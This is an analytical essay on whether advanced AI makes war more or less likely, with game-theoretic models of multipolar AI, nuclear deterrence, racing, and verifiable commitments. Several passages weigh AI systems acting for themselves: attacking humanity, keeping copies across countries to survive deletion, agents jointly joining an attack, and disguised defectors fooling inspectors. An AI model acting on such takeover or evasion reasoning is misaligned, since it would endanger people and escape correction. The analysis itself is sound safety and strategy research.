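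Zero may also be too high a payoff for a people facing extinction or permanent subjection. Suppose defeat lowers the loser's payoff by a further 2. Peace then lasts until *m* reaches about 1.07 instead of 0.53, because each state is more afraid of losing. Fearon saw this caution in nineteenth-century Europe. But decisive wars are no longer better than an expensive peace, because the average payoff from war cannot exceed 1.75 however strong offense is, while even the most heavily armed peace gives each state 1.84.

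Fear of elimination prevents war only if a state thinks not attacking is safer. When *m* is above 1, each side would rather attack first than be attacked, even if both would prefer peace. A trailing AI power that expects to lose its independence anyway may also have little to lose by fighting. Easy conquest could therefore make a desperate power more likely to attack, even if it makes secure powers more cautious.

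An AI system acting for itself might not share the fears that restrained European rulers, because it has no capital city to lose and can keep copies in several countries. It would have more reason for caution if a victorious rival could find and delete every copy.

### Whether new technology changes the balance much

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will change the offense-defense balance much, because earlier technological revolutions seem to have had little effect on it. Deaths in war as a share of world population varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to air strikes. The cost of computing has fallen by about seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. He suggests that every attacker also has to defend itself,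 so a technology that favours attack or defence need not favour one state over another. Defenders also adapt. If a cheap drone can sink an expensive ship, a navy will pay for almost any countermeasure that costs less than the ship.

O'Keefe (2024) replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that war deaths do not measure the offense-defense balance. A strong offense may cause more wars, but a strong defense may make each war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. He thinks changes in territory would be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled less than 1%. However, territory is also an imperfect measure, because states could have grown through better government or by settling empty land.

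His stronger point is that a temporary offensive advantage may be enough for conquest. A conquered people gains nothing if defenses improve a generation later, so stability over centuries is compatible with the elimination of many states. An attacker that expects its advantage to fade also has more reason to attack soon.

O'Keefe also argues that an AI attacking humanity might not need to defend against its own weapons. For example, it could poison the air if it no longer needed human workers. This exception is much weaker in a war between two AI systems, because both would depend on chips and electricity, and a weapon that destroyed one side's data centres could also destroy the other's. Tabarrok's argument that attackers must also defend themselves would apply again, provided the weaker system survived long enough to copy the weapon.

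AI uncovered software flaws in 2026, and slow patching gave attackers an opening to exploit them, but attacks have not risen in proportion. So far this fits Tabarrok's expectation that a new tool will change what both sides do without giving attackers a lasting advantage. But evidence from a current technology is a weak guide to a takeoff, in which one power might have a far better model than anyone else. The balance could also shift without any new kind of weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that growth in investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

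In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in ground wars, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit. If both sides could break into each other's military networks, neither could be sure that a complicated operation would work, which might discourage both from starting a war. An AI power that could secure its own networks while disabling its rival's would have a large advantage, at least for a short time.

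### Whether nuclear forces would survive

A nuclear-armed state is very hard to conquer as long as it has a second-strike capability. If AI let an attacker destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, nuclear weapons would instead give an enormous advantage to whoever struck first.

Fearon thinks this is unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, hidden bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and other components would have to work as planned, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, at least one would probably survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each.

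Better analysis would help the attacker find its targets, but defenders can make the search harder. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that combining data from many sensors may be computationally intractable, and that decoys can make the problem as hard as the defender likes. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them.

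Command systems are a more serious weakness. The figures above assume that each target survives or fails independently, but one successful intrusion might stop every launcher from receiving orders. Fearon recommends isolating these systems from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that an intrusion would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

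He is equally doubtful about a perfect missile defense. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that could no longer rely on missiles might smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities or release them from underwater drones near enemy ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defenses.

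Others expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence more than this. Davidson thinks that a large enough economic lead would eventually give the leading power the technology to disable a rival's nuclear forces. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Karl Mueller similarly argues that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right.

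Much of this disagreement is about whether threatened states would have time to respond. Fearon expects them to respond with decoys, new submarines and better communications, though he accepts that they may be slow. They would probably keep up in a takeoff lasting years but might not in one lasting months, although the attacker would also need time to build sensors and missiles on a huge scale. A cyberattack on command systems would need much less hardware, which makes it the most plausible way for a sudden lead in AI to threaten nuclear forces.

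AI could also be dangerous if it reduced the retaliation an attacker could expect without eliminating it. Fearon doubts that a government would then launch a premeditated attack. He worries more about a severe crisis, in which each side might decide to strike first because it feared that the other was about to.

Even a secure deterrent would protect only some AI powers, because a company or an AI system acting for itself has no missile submarines unless it seizes some or a state provides them.

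## How the number of independent AI actors changes the risk

Every additional AI power might start a catastrophe, but it might also help to stop one. To see the first effect, suppose that *N* powers each have a probability *p* of starting a catastrophe in a given year, and that they decide independently. They all refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

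1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Wars need two sides, and the number of possible pairs among *N* powers, *N*(*N* − 1)/2, grows much faster than *N*. The table assumes that each power has a 1% chance per year of starting a catastrophe and that each pair has a 1% chance per year of going to war.

| Powers | At least one starts a catastrophe | Possible pairs | At least one pair goes to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% |
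| 10 | 10% | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 63% | 4,950 | over 99.9% |

The last column exaggerates the danger, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. Today's almost 200 states form about 19,000 pairs, and only a handful of those are at war in any year. The second column suits catastrophes that one actor can cause alone, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses this calculation to estimate how long a civilization can last once thousands or millions of individuals are able to end it. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is again 63%. In the paper, these actors can include machine intelligences, and defenses reduce the number who can succeed.

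### When actors are not independent

AI systems trained on similar data may share the same flaws, and copies of one model almost certainly do. Suppose a common flaw leads ten systems to attack together in 1% of years and none of them to attack in the rest. The yearly chance of an attack is then 1%, compared with about 10% if each system had an independent 1% chance of attacking, but any attack would involve all ten systems and leave none of them to resist it.

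Not knowing *p* has a similar effect. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it still averages 1%, but the yearly risk from a hundred actors averages 47% instead of 63%. That total risk is about 10% if AI systems in general are fairly safe and about 85% if they are not.

Alliances reduce the number of separate decisions about war. If ten powers form two firm blocs, there is one possible conflict, between the blocs, instead of 45 between pairs of powers. But a quarrel between any two members of opposite blocs can draw in all the others, as happened in Europe in 1914.

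Deterrence makes *p* depend on *N*. If the threat of retaliation from nine others cuts each power's chance of attacking to a tenth, ten powers together are about as dangerous as one undeterred power. In a version of the Lag-Attack-Defense model with more than two AI systems, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that extra rivals make defense more attractive to everyone. But deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked. The victim has one suspect when there are two powers but nine when there are ten, and a cyberattack or disease outbreak may not reveal which of them was responsible.

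### Whether a thousand copies are one actor

An AI company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and how many independent actors they count as depends on the question. They count as roughly one when the question is whether the model shares human values, because they all came from the same training. They may count as thousands when the question is whether any copy will do something disastrous in unusual circumstances. If each of a thousand copies independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. In bargaining, they count as one actor only if an agreement with some of them binds the rest.

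Copies can also influence one another after they have started work. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one attack. Giving agents separate computers and tasks is therefore not enough to make them independent, though not every copy will necessarily take part.

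Counting AI actors by country can be just as misleading. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, every government that runs Agent-4 would count as a separate power, although the same AI advises them all. Copies of the same model could also diverge if their owners gave them different memories, further training or conflicting orders. Two armies using the same model might then be genuine enemies, although a flaw in that model could still disable both.

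### Safety in numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several AI systems would be safer for humans than one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single dominant system would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome. With many systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side. If there are ten, the chance that at least one shares human values is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

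However, one friendly system may not be enough. The chance of having at least two among ten is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 7%, which is lower than the 10% chance that a single system is friendly. The required share matters even more in a larger population. With a hundred systems, the chance that at least five share human values is 98%, but the chance that at least twenty do is only 0.2%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned systems, and their argument works only if that mass is smaller than the share developers can be expected to produce.

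A reader of their draft doubted that there would be a mix of friendly and unfriendly systems. Developers may be so bad at aligning AI that nearly every system fails, or so good at it that nearly every one succeeds, so a world with one friendly system in ten would be unlikely. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all ten systems share human values and a 90% chance that none does. Humans then have no better odds with ten systems than with one.

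The argument for safety in numbers conflicts with the *N*-actor calculation only if a hostile system can do harm that the others cannot stop. Suppose that every system that does not share human values attacks once, and that each attack gets past the others' defenses with probability *q*. Humans do well if at least one system shares their values and no attack succeeds. For ten systems, the probability of this is

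(1 − 0.9*q*)^10 − [0.9(1 − *q*)]^10.

The first term covers the cases in which every system either shares human values or attacks and fails. The second term removes the case in which all ten are hostile, because humans would then have no ally even if every attack failed.

| Chance that an attack succeeds, *q* | Chance that humans do well with ten systems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 10% |
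| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 billion |

Ten systems are therefore safer than one only if each hostile attack has less than about a 20% chance of success. The offense-defense balance determines whether more AI powers protect humanity or endanger it. The 20% threshold depends on the invented 10% rate of shared values and assumes that each hostile system attacks once. Repeated attacks would lower the threshold, and deterrence would raise it by preventing some attacks.

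Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that lasting conflict could reverse their conclusion. Humans could die as bystanders in a long war among AI systems, even if many of the systems were friendly. A single system with uncertain values might then be preferable.

### Harm by well-meaning actors

Having many actors can be dangerous even if all of them want the best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects all the others. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The action is therefore taken whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive, even if the average estimate is negative.

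Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The formula is the same as for hostile actors, but *p* is now the probability of an honest mistake.

For example, an AI power might wrongly conclude that a rival's project was about to destroy the world, and attack it for everyone's sake. A single actor might also publish a dangerous discovery because it believed that doing so would help everyone. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

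The unilateralist's curse also affects treaties that every party must ratify, because any one party can block them. If ten powers each have a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the treaty fails about 82% of the time. Having more AI powers could therefore make harmful actions more likely and agreements to prevent them harder to reach.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, demand a more favourable estimate before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. In the example with a true value of −1, at least one of five actors wrongly goes ahead 58% of the time, but a majority is wrong only 3% of the time. States may have no institution to defer to, and a country might vote while intending to ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that many people in history who defied the majority seem to have done good, such as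 Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, but they suspect that such successes are easier to remember than failures.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that fully rational actors would be more careful. Each would realise that its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction is evidence against acting. But if everyone always held back, inaction would not be evidence of anything. In the solution the essay examines, actors with a favourable impression of the action go ahead only some of the time.

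In its example, fifteen scientists are deciding whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each judges correctly 75% of the time. If they all trust their own judgement, someone publishes a harmful paper 99% of the time. In the rational solution, a scientist who favours publication goes ahead about 15% of the time. The chance that a harmful paper appears falls to 43%, but a beneficial paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the paper was harmful or beneficial.

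AI systems might reason this way more reliably than people do, but they would need to share a goal and trust one another's reasoning. Rivals with different goals would also treat a vote as a way to win, so the best of these remedies is hardest to use where war is most likely.

### What more competitors do to safety

The number of competitors may also affect how dangerous each AI system is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

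A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, *e*, measures how much they mind losing. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Giving up a little safety, ε, raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *se*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. These are equal when

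*s* = μ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

The result can differ if teams know more. The following risks come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity set at 0.5.

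| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams reduces the risk only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If every team's capability is public, a close rival forces the leader to hurry, and having more teams makes a close rival more likely.

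In this model, information about rivals often increases the danger, whereas in Fearon's account of war it helps rivals reach a peaceful settlement. An inspection system could therefore make war less likely but a race more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects, which would reduce enmity and the number of teams.

The model ends when the first team succeeds, so it does not cover a world in which several AI powers survive. But if competition makes each system less safe, *p* in the *N*-actor calculation rises with *N*. Suppose each system has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe when there are two developers, and a 3% chance when there are ten. The total yearly chance then rises from 2% to 26%. If each system's chance stayed at 1%, the total would rise to only 10%.

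### Two great powers or many

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether the world is more stable with two great powers or with several. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known advocate of two, argued that each knows where the danger comes from and relies mainly on its own strength. With several, a state may misjudge who will fight on which side, leave others to resist an aggressor, or follow an indispensable ally into war.

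Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in 1964. As the number of powers grows, each has more possible partners and less attention to spare for any one rival. They thought a dispute was unlikely to escalate into war unless it took up a large enough share of a government's attention. A power with one rival can give it full attention, while a power with nine can give each only a ninth on average. If the yearly chance of war between any two powers fell in the same proportion, from 1% to 0.11%, the chance of at least one war a year among ten powers would be about 5% instead of 36%.

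AI could weaken this argument, because a power with enough computing hardware could assign thousands of AI analysts to every rival at once. AI could also weaken Waltz's argument, if those analysts were better than today's governments at predicting who would join a war.

The historical evidence is thin. The Cold War is the only clear modern case of two great powers, and they did not go to war with each other, but both had nuclear weapons, which may explain the peace better than the number of powers does. There were several great powers when both world wars began, but also in the century after 1815, when no war involved all of them. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared how concentrated military and economic strength was among the great powers with how much those powers fought between 1820 and 1965. Greater concentration was associated with more war in the nineteenth century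 and less in the twentieth.

*Assumption Testing*, a study by the American think tank Stimson Center, questioned the belief that a two-sided competition with China would be better for the United States than a world of several powers. Scholars also disagree about how many great powers there are now. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States still had no equal, though it was less dominant than twenty years earlier.

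This record gives little reason to prefer two AI powers over five, or the reverse. It also concerns states that rarely disappeared after a single defeat, whereas an AI power that fell behind might be eliminated in its first war.

### The case for many AI powers and its critics

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that promotes the Foresight Institute's funding for decentralised AI, argues that people have examined the dangers of having many AI powers much more carefully than the dangers of having one. A single authority could impose its values permanently, and people willing to be ruthless would compete to control it. If it made a catastrophic mistake or its AI deceived it, there might be no outsider able to notice. Trying to create such an authority might also provoke a preventive attack.

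The essay concedes that many powers would bring their own dangers, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons, repeated takeover attempts, and competition that leaves everyone worse off. It concludes only that a world of many powers might be the lesser evil. Its historical argument is that concentrated power has gone with totalitarianism and genocide, but the governments in question faced no rivals at home and often had powerful enemies abroad. The history therefore better supports dividing power within countries than having many armed AI powers.

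Millidge offers a different reason to welcome several powers. If the first advanced AI is flawed but cannot take over, developers can learn from it and build better ones, as they did with language models, but they would get no second attempt if it became dominant. He also thinks developers would have less reason to neglect safety if coming second meant losing some customers rather than everything. The race that Armstrong and colleagues model is different because they assume a very large prize for the winner.

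He agrees that a single hostile AI could do immense damage if offense had a large advantage. Without that advantage, other AI systems might contain the hostile one, much as societies contain criminals without being destroyed by them. This comparison is reassuring only if no criminal can get a weapon that kills millions.

The critics' most serious long-term objection is that competition could change the AI systems themselves. Suppose two systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles in size each year, while the other uses a tenth of its potential growth to help humans and grows by 90% a year. The second system's share of their combined resources falls from 50% to 37% after ten years and 7% after fifty. Neither has attacked the other, and the helpful system has kept its values, but it can no longer protect anyone from its rival. Rules limiting expansion could prevent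 this if the powers could enforce them.

Millidge also points out that measures to stop a hostile AI from taking over would keep a friendly one from removing its hostile rivals. Strong defenses therefore make it safer to live among many AI powers but harder to get rid of the dangerous ones.

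## Why advanced AI might make war less likely

Rival states often fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war because they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other's promises. Advanced AI might remove both obstacles, and it might also make peace more profitable. Most of the arguments for these claims come from game theory, but there is a little evidence from past disputes between states and from experiments on language models.

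### Better forecasts of who would win

Two powers cannot reach a deal to avoid war if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the limit is 125%. Powers that put their own chances at 70% and 65% exceed it, with a total of 135%. If AI analysts brought those estimates down to 62% and 45%, the total would be 107% and a deal would be possible. The forecasts do not have to be accurate, as long as they roughly agree.

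Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to take part in military disputes with many casualties. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, an essay on LessWrong, cites their study as weak historical evidence that better prediction could make war less likely. But it says better prediction probably would not do much to prevent wars between great powers, because states may respond with new forms of secrecy. In a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states that start out with no secrets may create some, for example by arming unpredictably.

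Governments may also trust only their own national forecasting systems and dismiss their rivals' results, much as people came to judge pandemic models by their politics. Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree because they may analyse the same data in different ways. Two AI powers with similar systems would disagree less, unless each system was biased towards its own side.

Language models have shown this bias. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models and privately asked each debater for its chance of winning after every speech. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. If two sides were that confident at the end, their estimates would add up to 1.67, and they could reach a deal only if war would destroy at least 40% of the prize. But when models debated copies of themselves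 and knew that their chance was exactly 50%, their final estimates averaged 57%. Two such estimates add up to 1.14, which is within the limit of 1.25.

The experiment is only a rough guide, because each model argued for an assigned side and all ten are now old. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger or more capable models were less overconfident. A better test would put rival developers' models on opposite sides of the same war game and compare their forecasts with the result.

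Good forecasts would not prevent wars that leaders want for other reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that a dictator may start a war to suppress dissent at home, and may benefit even if the country loses.

### Programs that keep promises

A promise is more convincing if the other side can read the code that will carry it out. Suppose two powers each choose whether to keep or break a truce, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Each gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that power gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without a way to bind themselves, both break the truce and get 1 instead of 3.

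Now suppose that each power hands the decision to a program that can read the other's program before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. His program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If both powers run it, each gets 3. If one power switches to any other program, its opponent's program defects and the power that switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

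*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that exact matching is brittle, since even an extra space in the code would end the cooperation. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study less brittle programs. One searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not.

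When two such programs interact, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can prove the statement itself. The programs' rules ensure that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists, provided that the programs can search for long enough.

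The table shows what each program earns for its owner.

| Rival's program | Copy-matching program | Proof-searching program |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 3 | 3 |
| A reworded version of the same rule | 1 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 5 | 3 |

Programs might also help a state prove its strength without giving away military secrets. In 1904 Japan could not convince Russia of its strength without revealing its plan of attack. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study programs that reveal private information only under certain conditions. Such a program might show a war plan to the other side's program only if that program would use it to agree on terms and could not pass it to its generals.

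Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can understand code of this kind. They gave twelve models the source code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled the names in the code. In another experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play against each other. Agents told to deceive used feints, but did not do much better than their opponents.

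### Whether inspection would be good enough

An advanced AI's decisions come from a neural network, not from a few readable lines of code. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay that defends AI-enforced agreements, concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself reveal how the model will behave. A rival also has to know that the model it inspected is the one that controls the missiles, and that there are no other copies elsewhere.

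*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a 2022 essay by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers why capable AI systems might still fight wars that leave all of them worse off. It suggests that an AI could let its rival examine copies of it until the rival was satisfied, or that the two could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. *Freeing Thucydides* adds that rivals could hold a model's weights in joint custody. If both sides had also checked the hardware, they would know which model was running, but not how it would behave in untested situations.

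According to the essay, verification only has to be good enough to make a deal better than the alternative. The accuracy required depends on how much a cheater could gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a disguised defector fools the inspectors with probability *e* and gets 5, and otherwise meets defection and gets 1. The expected payoff from cheating is 1 + 4*e*, which is more than the 3 from honest cooperation only if *e* is above 50%. If successful cheating won control of the world, worth 100, inspectors would have to catch about 98% of attempts to deter it. Prediction that is right 88% of the time might therefore support an ordinary trade agreement but not a deal on which a power's survival depends.

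Partial transparency may still help. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that received more information about their opponents could sustain more cooperation. The programs and the game were simple, and Critch and colleagues warn that researchers still poorly understand the outcomes of such games.

### When commitments cause wars

The tools that make a promise credible can also make a threat credible. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger in 1960 with two people bargaining by letter. Each signs a binding demand before receiving the other's letter, and they end up committed to incompatible positions.

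Suppose two equal powers dispute a prize worth 1, and each expects 0.4 from war. If neither can make binding commitments, they split the prize evenly. Now let each secretly decide whether to bind itself to accept no less than 0.58. A power that has not committed gives way, because the remaining 0.42 is better than war, but two committed powers fight. Let *q* be the chance that the rival has committed. Committing and staying flexible are equally good when

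0.4*q* + 0.58(1 − *q*) = 0.42*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 0.8. If both powers commit at that rate, they go to war 64% of the time, and each can expect only 0.436 instead of 0.5. There are also peaceful equilibria in which one power commits and the other gives way, but each power would rather be the one that commits. If war destroyed half the prize, the chance of war would be only about 10%.

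Programs that can read each other could avoid this. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions adding a conditional renegotiation clause to a commitment. Each power could keep its demand of 0.58 but agree to an even split if its rival had made the same demand and included the same clause. Two such powers would each get 0.5 without fighting.

The period before AI systems can make such sophisticated commitments is a harder problem. A power may rush to commit early so that its rival has to adapt. The rival may deliberately stop listening to show that an early commitment cannot influence it, and DiGiovanni warns that both may do this at once. Clifton and colleagues also name strategic pressure early in the takeoff as a reason AI systems might fight despite being good at making commitments. Conditional commitments are therefore most likely to prevent war if the powers can inspect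 each other before making binding demands.

### Monitoring and mediation

AI could monitor treaty compliance continuously and cheaply. Suppose a treaty freezes AI development, but one power cheats and doubles its AI capability every month. If inspectors take six months to detect this, the cheater will be 64 times as capable as its rival. If AI monitoring detects it within a week, the cheater will be less than 20% ahead, and the rival will still have time to respond.

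*AI prediction services and risks of war* predicts that easier monitoring will change the agreements states make. States could sign short-term deals and renegotiate them often, or write contracts whose terms depend on events. A distrusted state could join an agreement on poor terms and earn better ones by behaving well.

An AI mediator could help when each side has secrets it cannot safely show the other. It might examine both sides' forces, calculate terms that each should prefer to war, and reveal only those terms. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* similarly suggests that advanced AI could act as an arbiter that both parties trust. The mediator would have to check what each side told it, because either could get better terms by exaggerating its strength.

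Monitoring and mediation are of little use if nobody can punish violations. *Freeing Thucydides* therefore proposes giving AI systems control of weapons, with strong guarantees that they would follow agreed rules indefinitely. This arrangement would permanently end the rivalry.

Leaders would have to trust those systems. The essay argues that AI will already be running much of the economy and the armed forces, so leaders will be used to relying on it. But each leader will be used to relying on their own country's AI, and both sides have to trust the enforcer. A reader objected that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing everything may become intolerable and lead to war first. The essay does not show that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases this danger, and its author accepts that one power may gain a decisive advantage while the others are still negotiating.

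Researchers could test part of this argument with current models. They could have a model mediate simulated disputes while each side tries to mislead it, then measure how often it leaks a secret or recommends terms that one side should refuse. This would not show whether governments would accept a model's advice. *AI prediction services and risks of war* notes that officials often have little personal incentive to reform international institutions, even when better ones are available.

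### Peace in a fast-growing economy

The faster an economy grows, the more output it loses when a war interrupts its growth. Suppose a one-year war halts growth without destroying anything. If output normally doubles every year, it will have doubled one time fewer by any date after the war, so it will be half of what it would have been. The same interruption would reduce later output by only about 3% in an economy growing at 3% a year, and by 94% in one that doubles every three months.

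A loss of half raises *d* to 0.5 and the limit on the sum of the two sides' estimated chances of victory to 2. The sum can reach 2 only if both sides are certain of victory, so disagreement about who would win could no longer cause a war by itself. This assumes that the lost growth never returns, but West Germany and Japan grew unusually fast after 1945 and made up much of the growth they had lost.

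Growth also makes conquest less attractive. In an economy that doubles yearly, seizing territory that adds 10% to output is worth about seven weeks of growth. But some things, such as land for solar panels, may become more valuable because nobody can manufacture more of them.

*Coercive Cooperation* argues that a power that sees the possible joint gains should press its rival towards arrangements that benefit both. It also lists obstacles, including armed forces organised around winning and the fear that a rival will exploit any move towards cooperation.

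This case for peace is much weaker if the powers care more about their share of the future than about its size. A war that halts both economies for a year leaves their shares unchanged. If an attack halts the rival's economy for a year and the attacker's for only three months, the attacker's share of their combined output rises from 50% to about 63%. If growth accelerates, as in Forethought's model, the larger side's share keeps rising, so a small early gain could outweigh a large loss of output.

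Outsiders would change this calculation. If two of three equal powers fight for a year and their output doesn't grow, while the other power doubles its output, that power's share of the total rises from a third to a half. Two rivals that cared only about their shares would then have a good reason not to fight each other, unless they could draw the other power into the war.

People have made similar predictions before. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that trade and finance had made conquest unprofitable, and in the 1890s the financier Jan Bloch predicted that modern firearms would turn a great war into a ruinous stalemate. Both were largely right about the damage, but the First World War happened anyway. Goldstein notes that some scholars think Germany fought to stop Russia from growing stronger. The prospect of such damage deters a declining power only if it outweighs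 what that power expects to lose by not fighting. Nuclear weapons have a better record of deterring war, perhaps because the damage they would cause is much greater and more obvious.

The argument from growth has the same weakness as Angell's, whereas verifiable commitments would directly address the fear of a rising rival. Neither growth nor verifiable commitments would remove every cause of war. *The puzzle of war* adds irrational leaders and unreasonable preferences to Fearon's explanations, and a government can ignore good advice from an AI as easily as it can from a diplomat.

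### Patience and the willingness to gamble

An AI system might plan much further ahead than a human government. A power station that yields one unit of benefit a year forever is worth 20 units to an owner who values each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's, and 100 units to one who values them at 99%. The more patient owner would lose more if a war destroyed it.

However, a captured power station is also worth five times as much to the more patient owner. Patience makes peace more attractive only if the losses from war last longer than the gains, as when a raid captures a stockpile but the attacker loses its factories. If one expensive campaign would bring permanent control, a more patient power has more reason to fight.

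Attitudes to risk could matter more. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half of a fortune to an even chance of all or nothing. Suppose a power values a share *x* of the prize at √*x*, so each additional unit matters less than the last. An even chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the prize is then worth 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.2. An AI whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources would want at least 0.4. Two cautious powers can therefore agree on any division that gives each between 0.2 and 0.8 of the prize, but two such AI systems can agree only on one that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6.

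A weak AI of this kind might gamble on a war it would probably lose. If it held 1% of the world's resources and had a 2% chance of winning everything in a war that destroyed a fifth of them, its expected share from fighting would be 1.6%, more than it already had. The cautious power would need about an 11% chance of winning to take the same risk. The AI's rivals could prevent the war by offering it a slightly larger share, but only if they recognised the danger and could make a deal that would hold.

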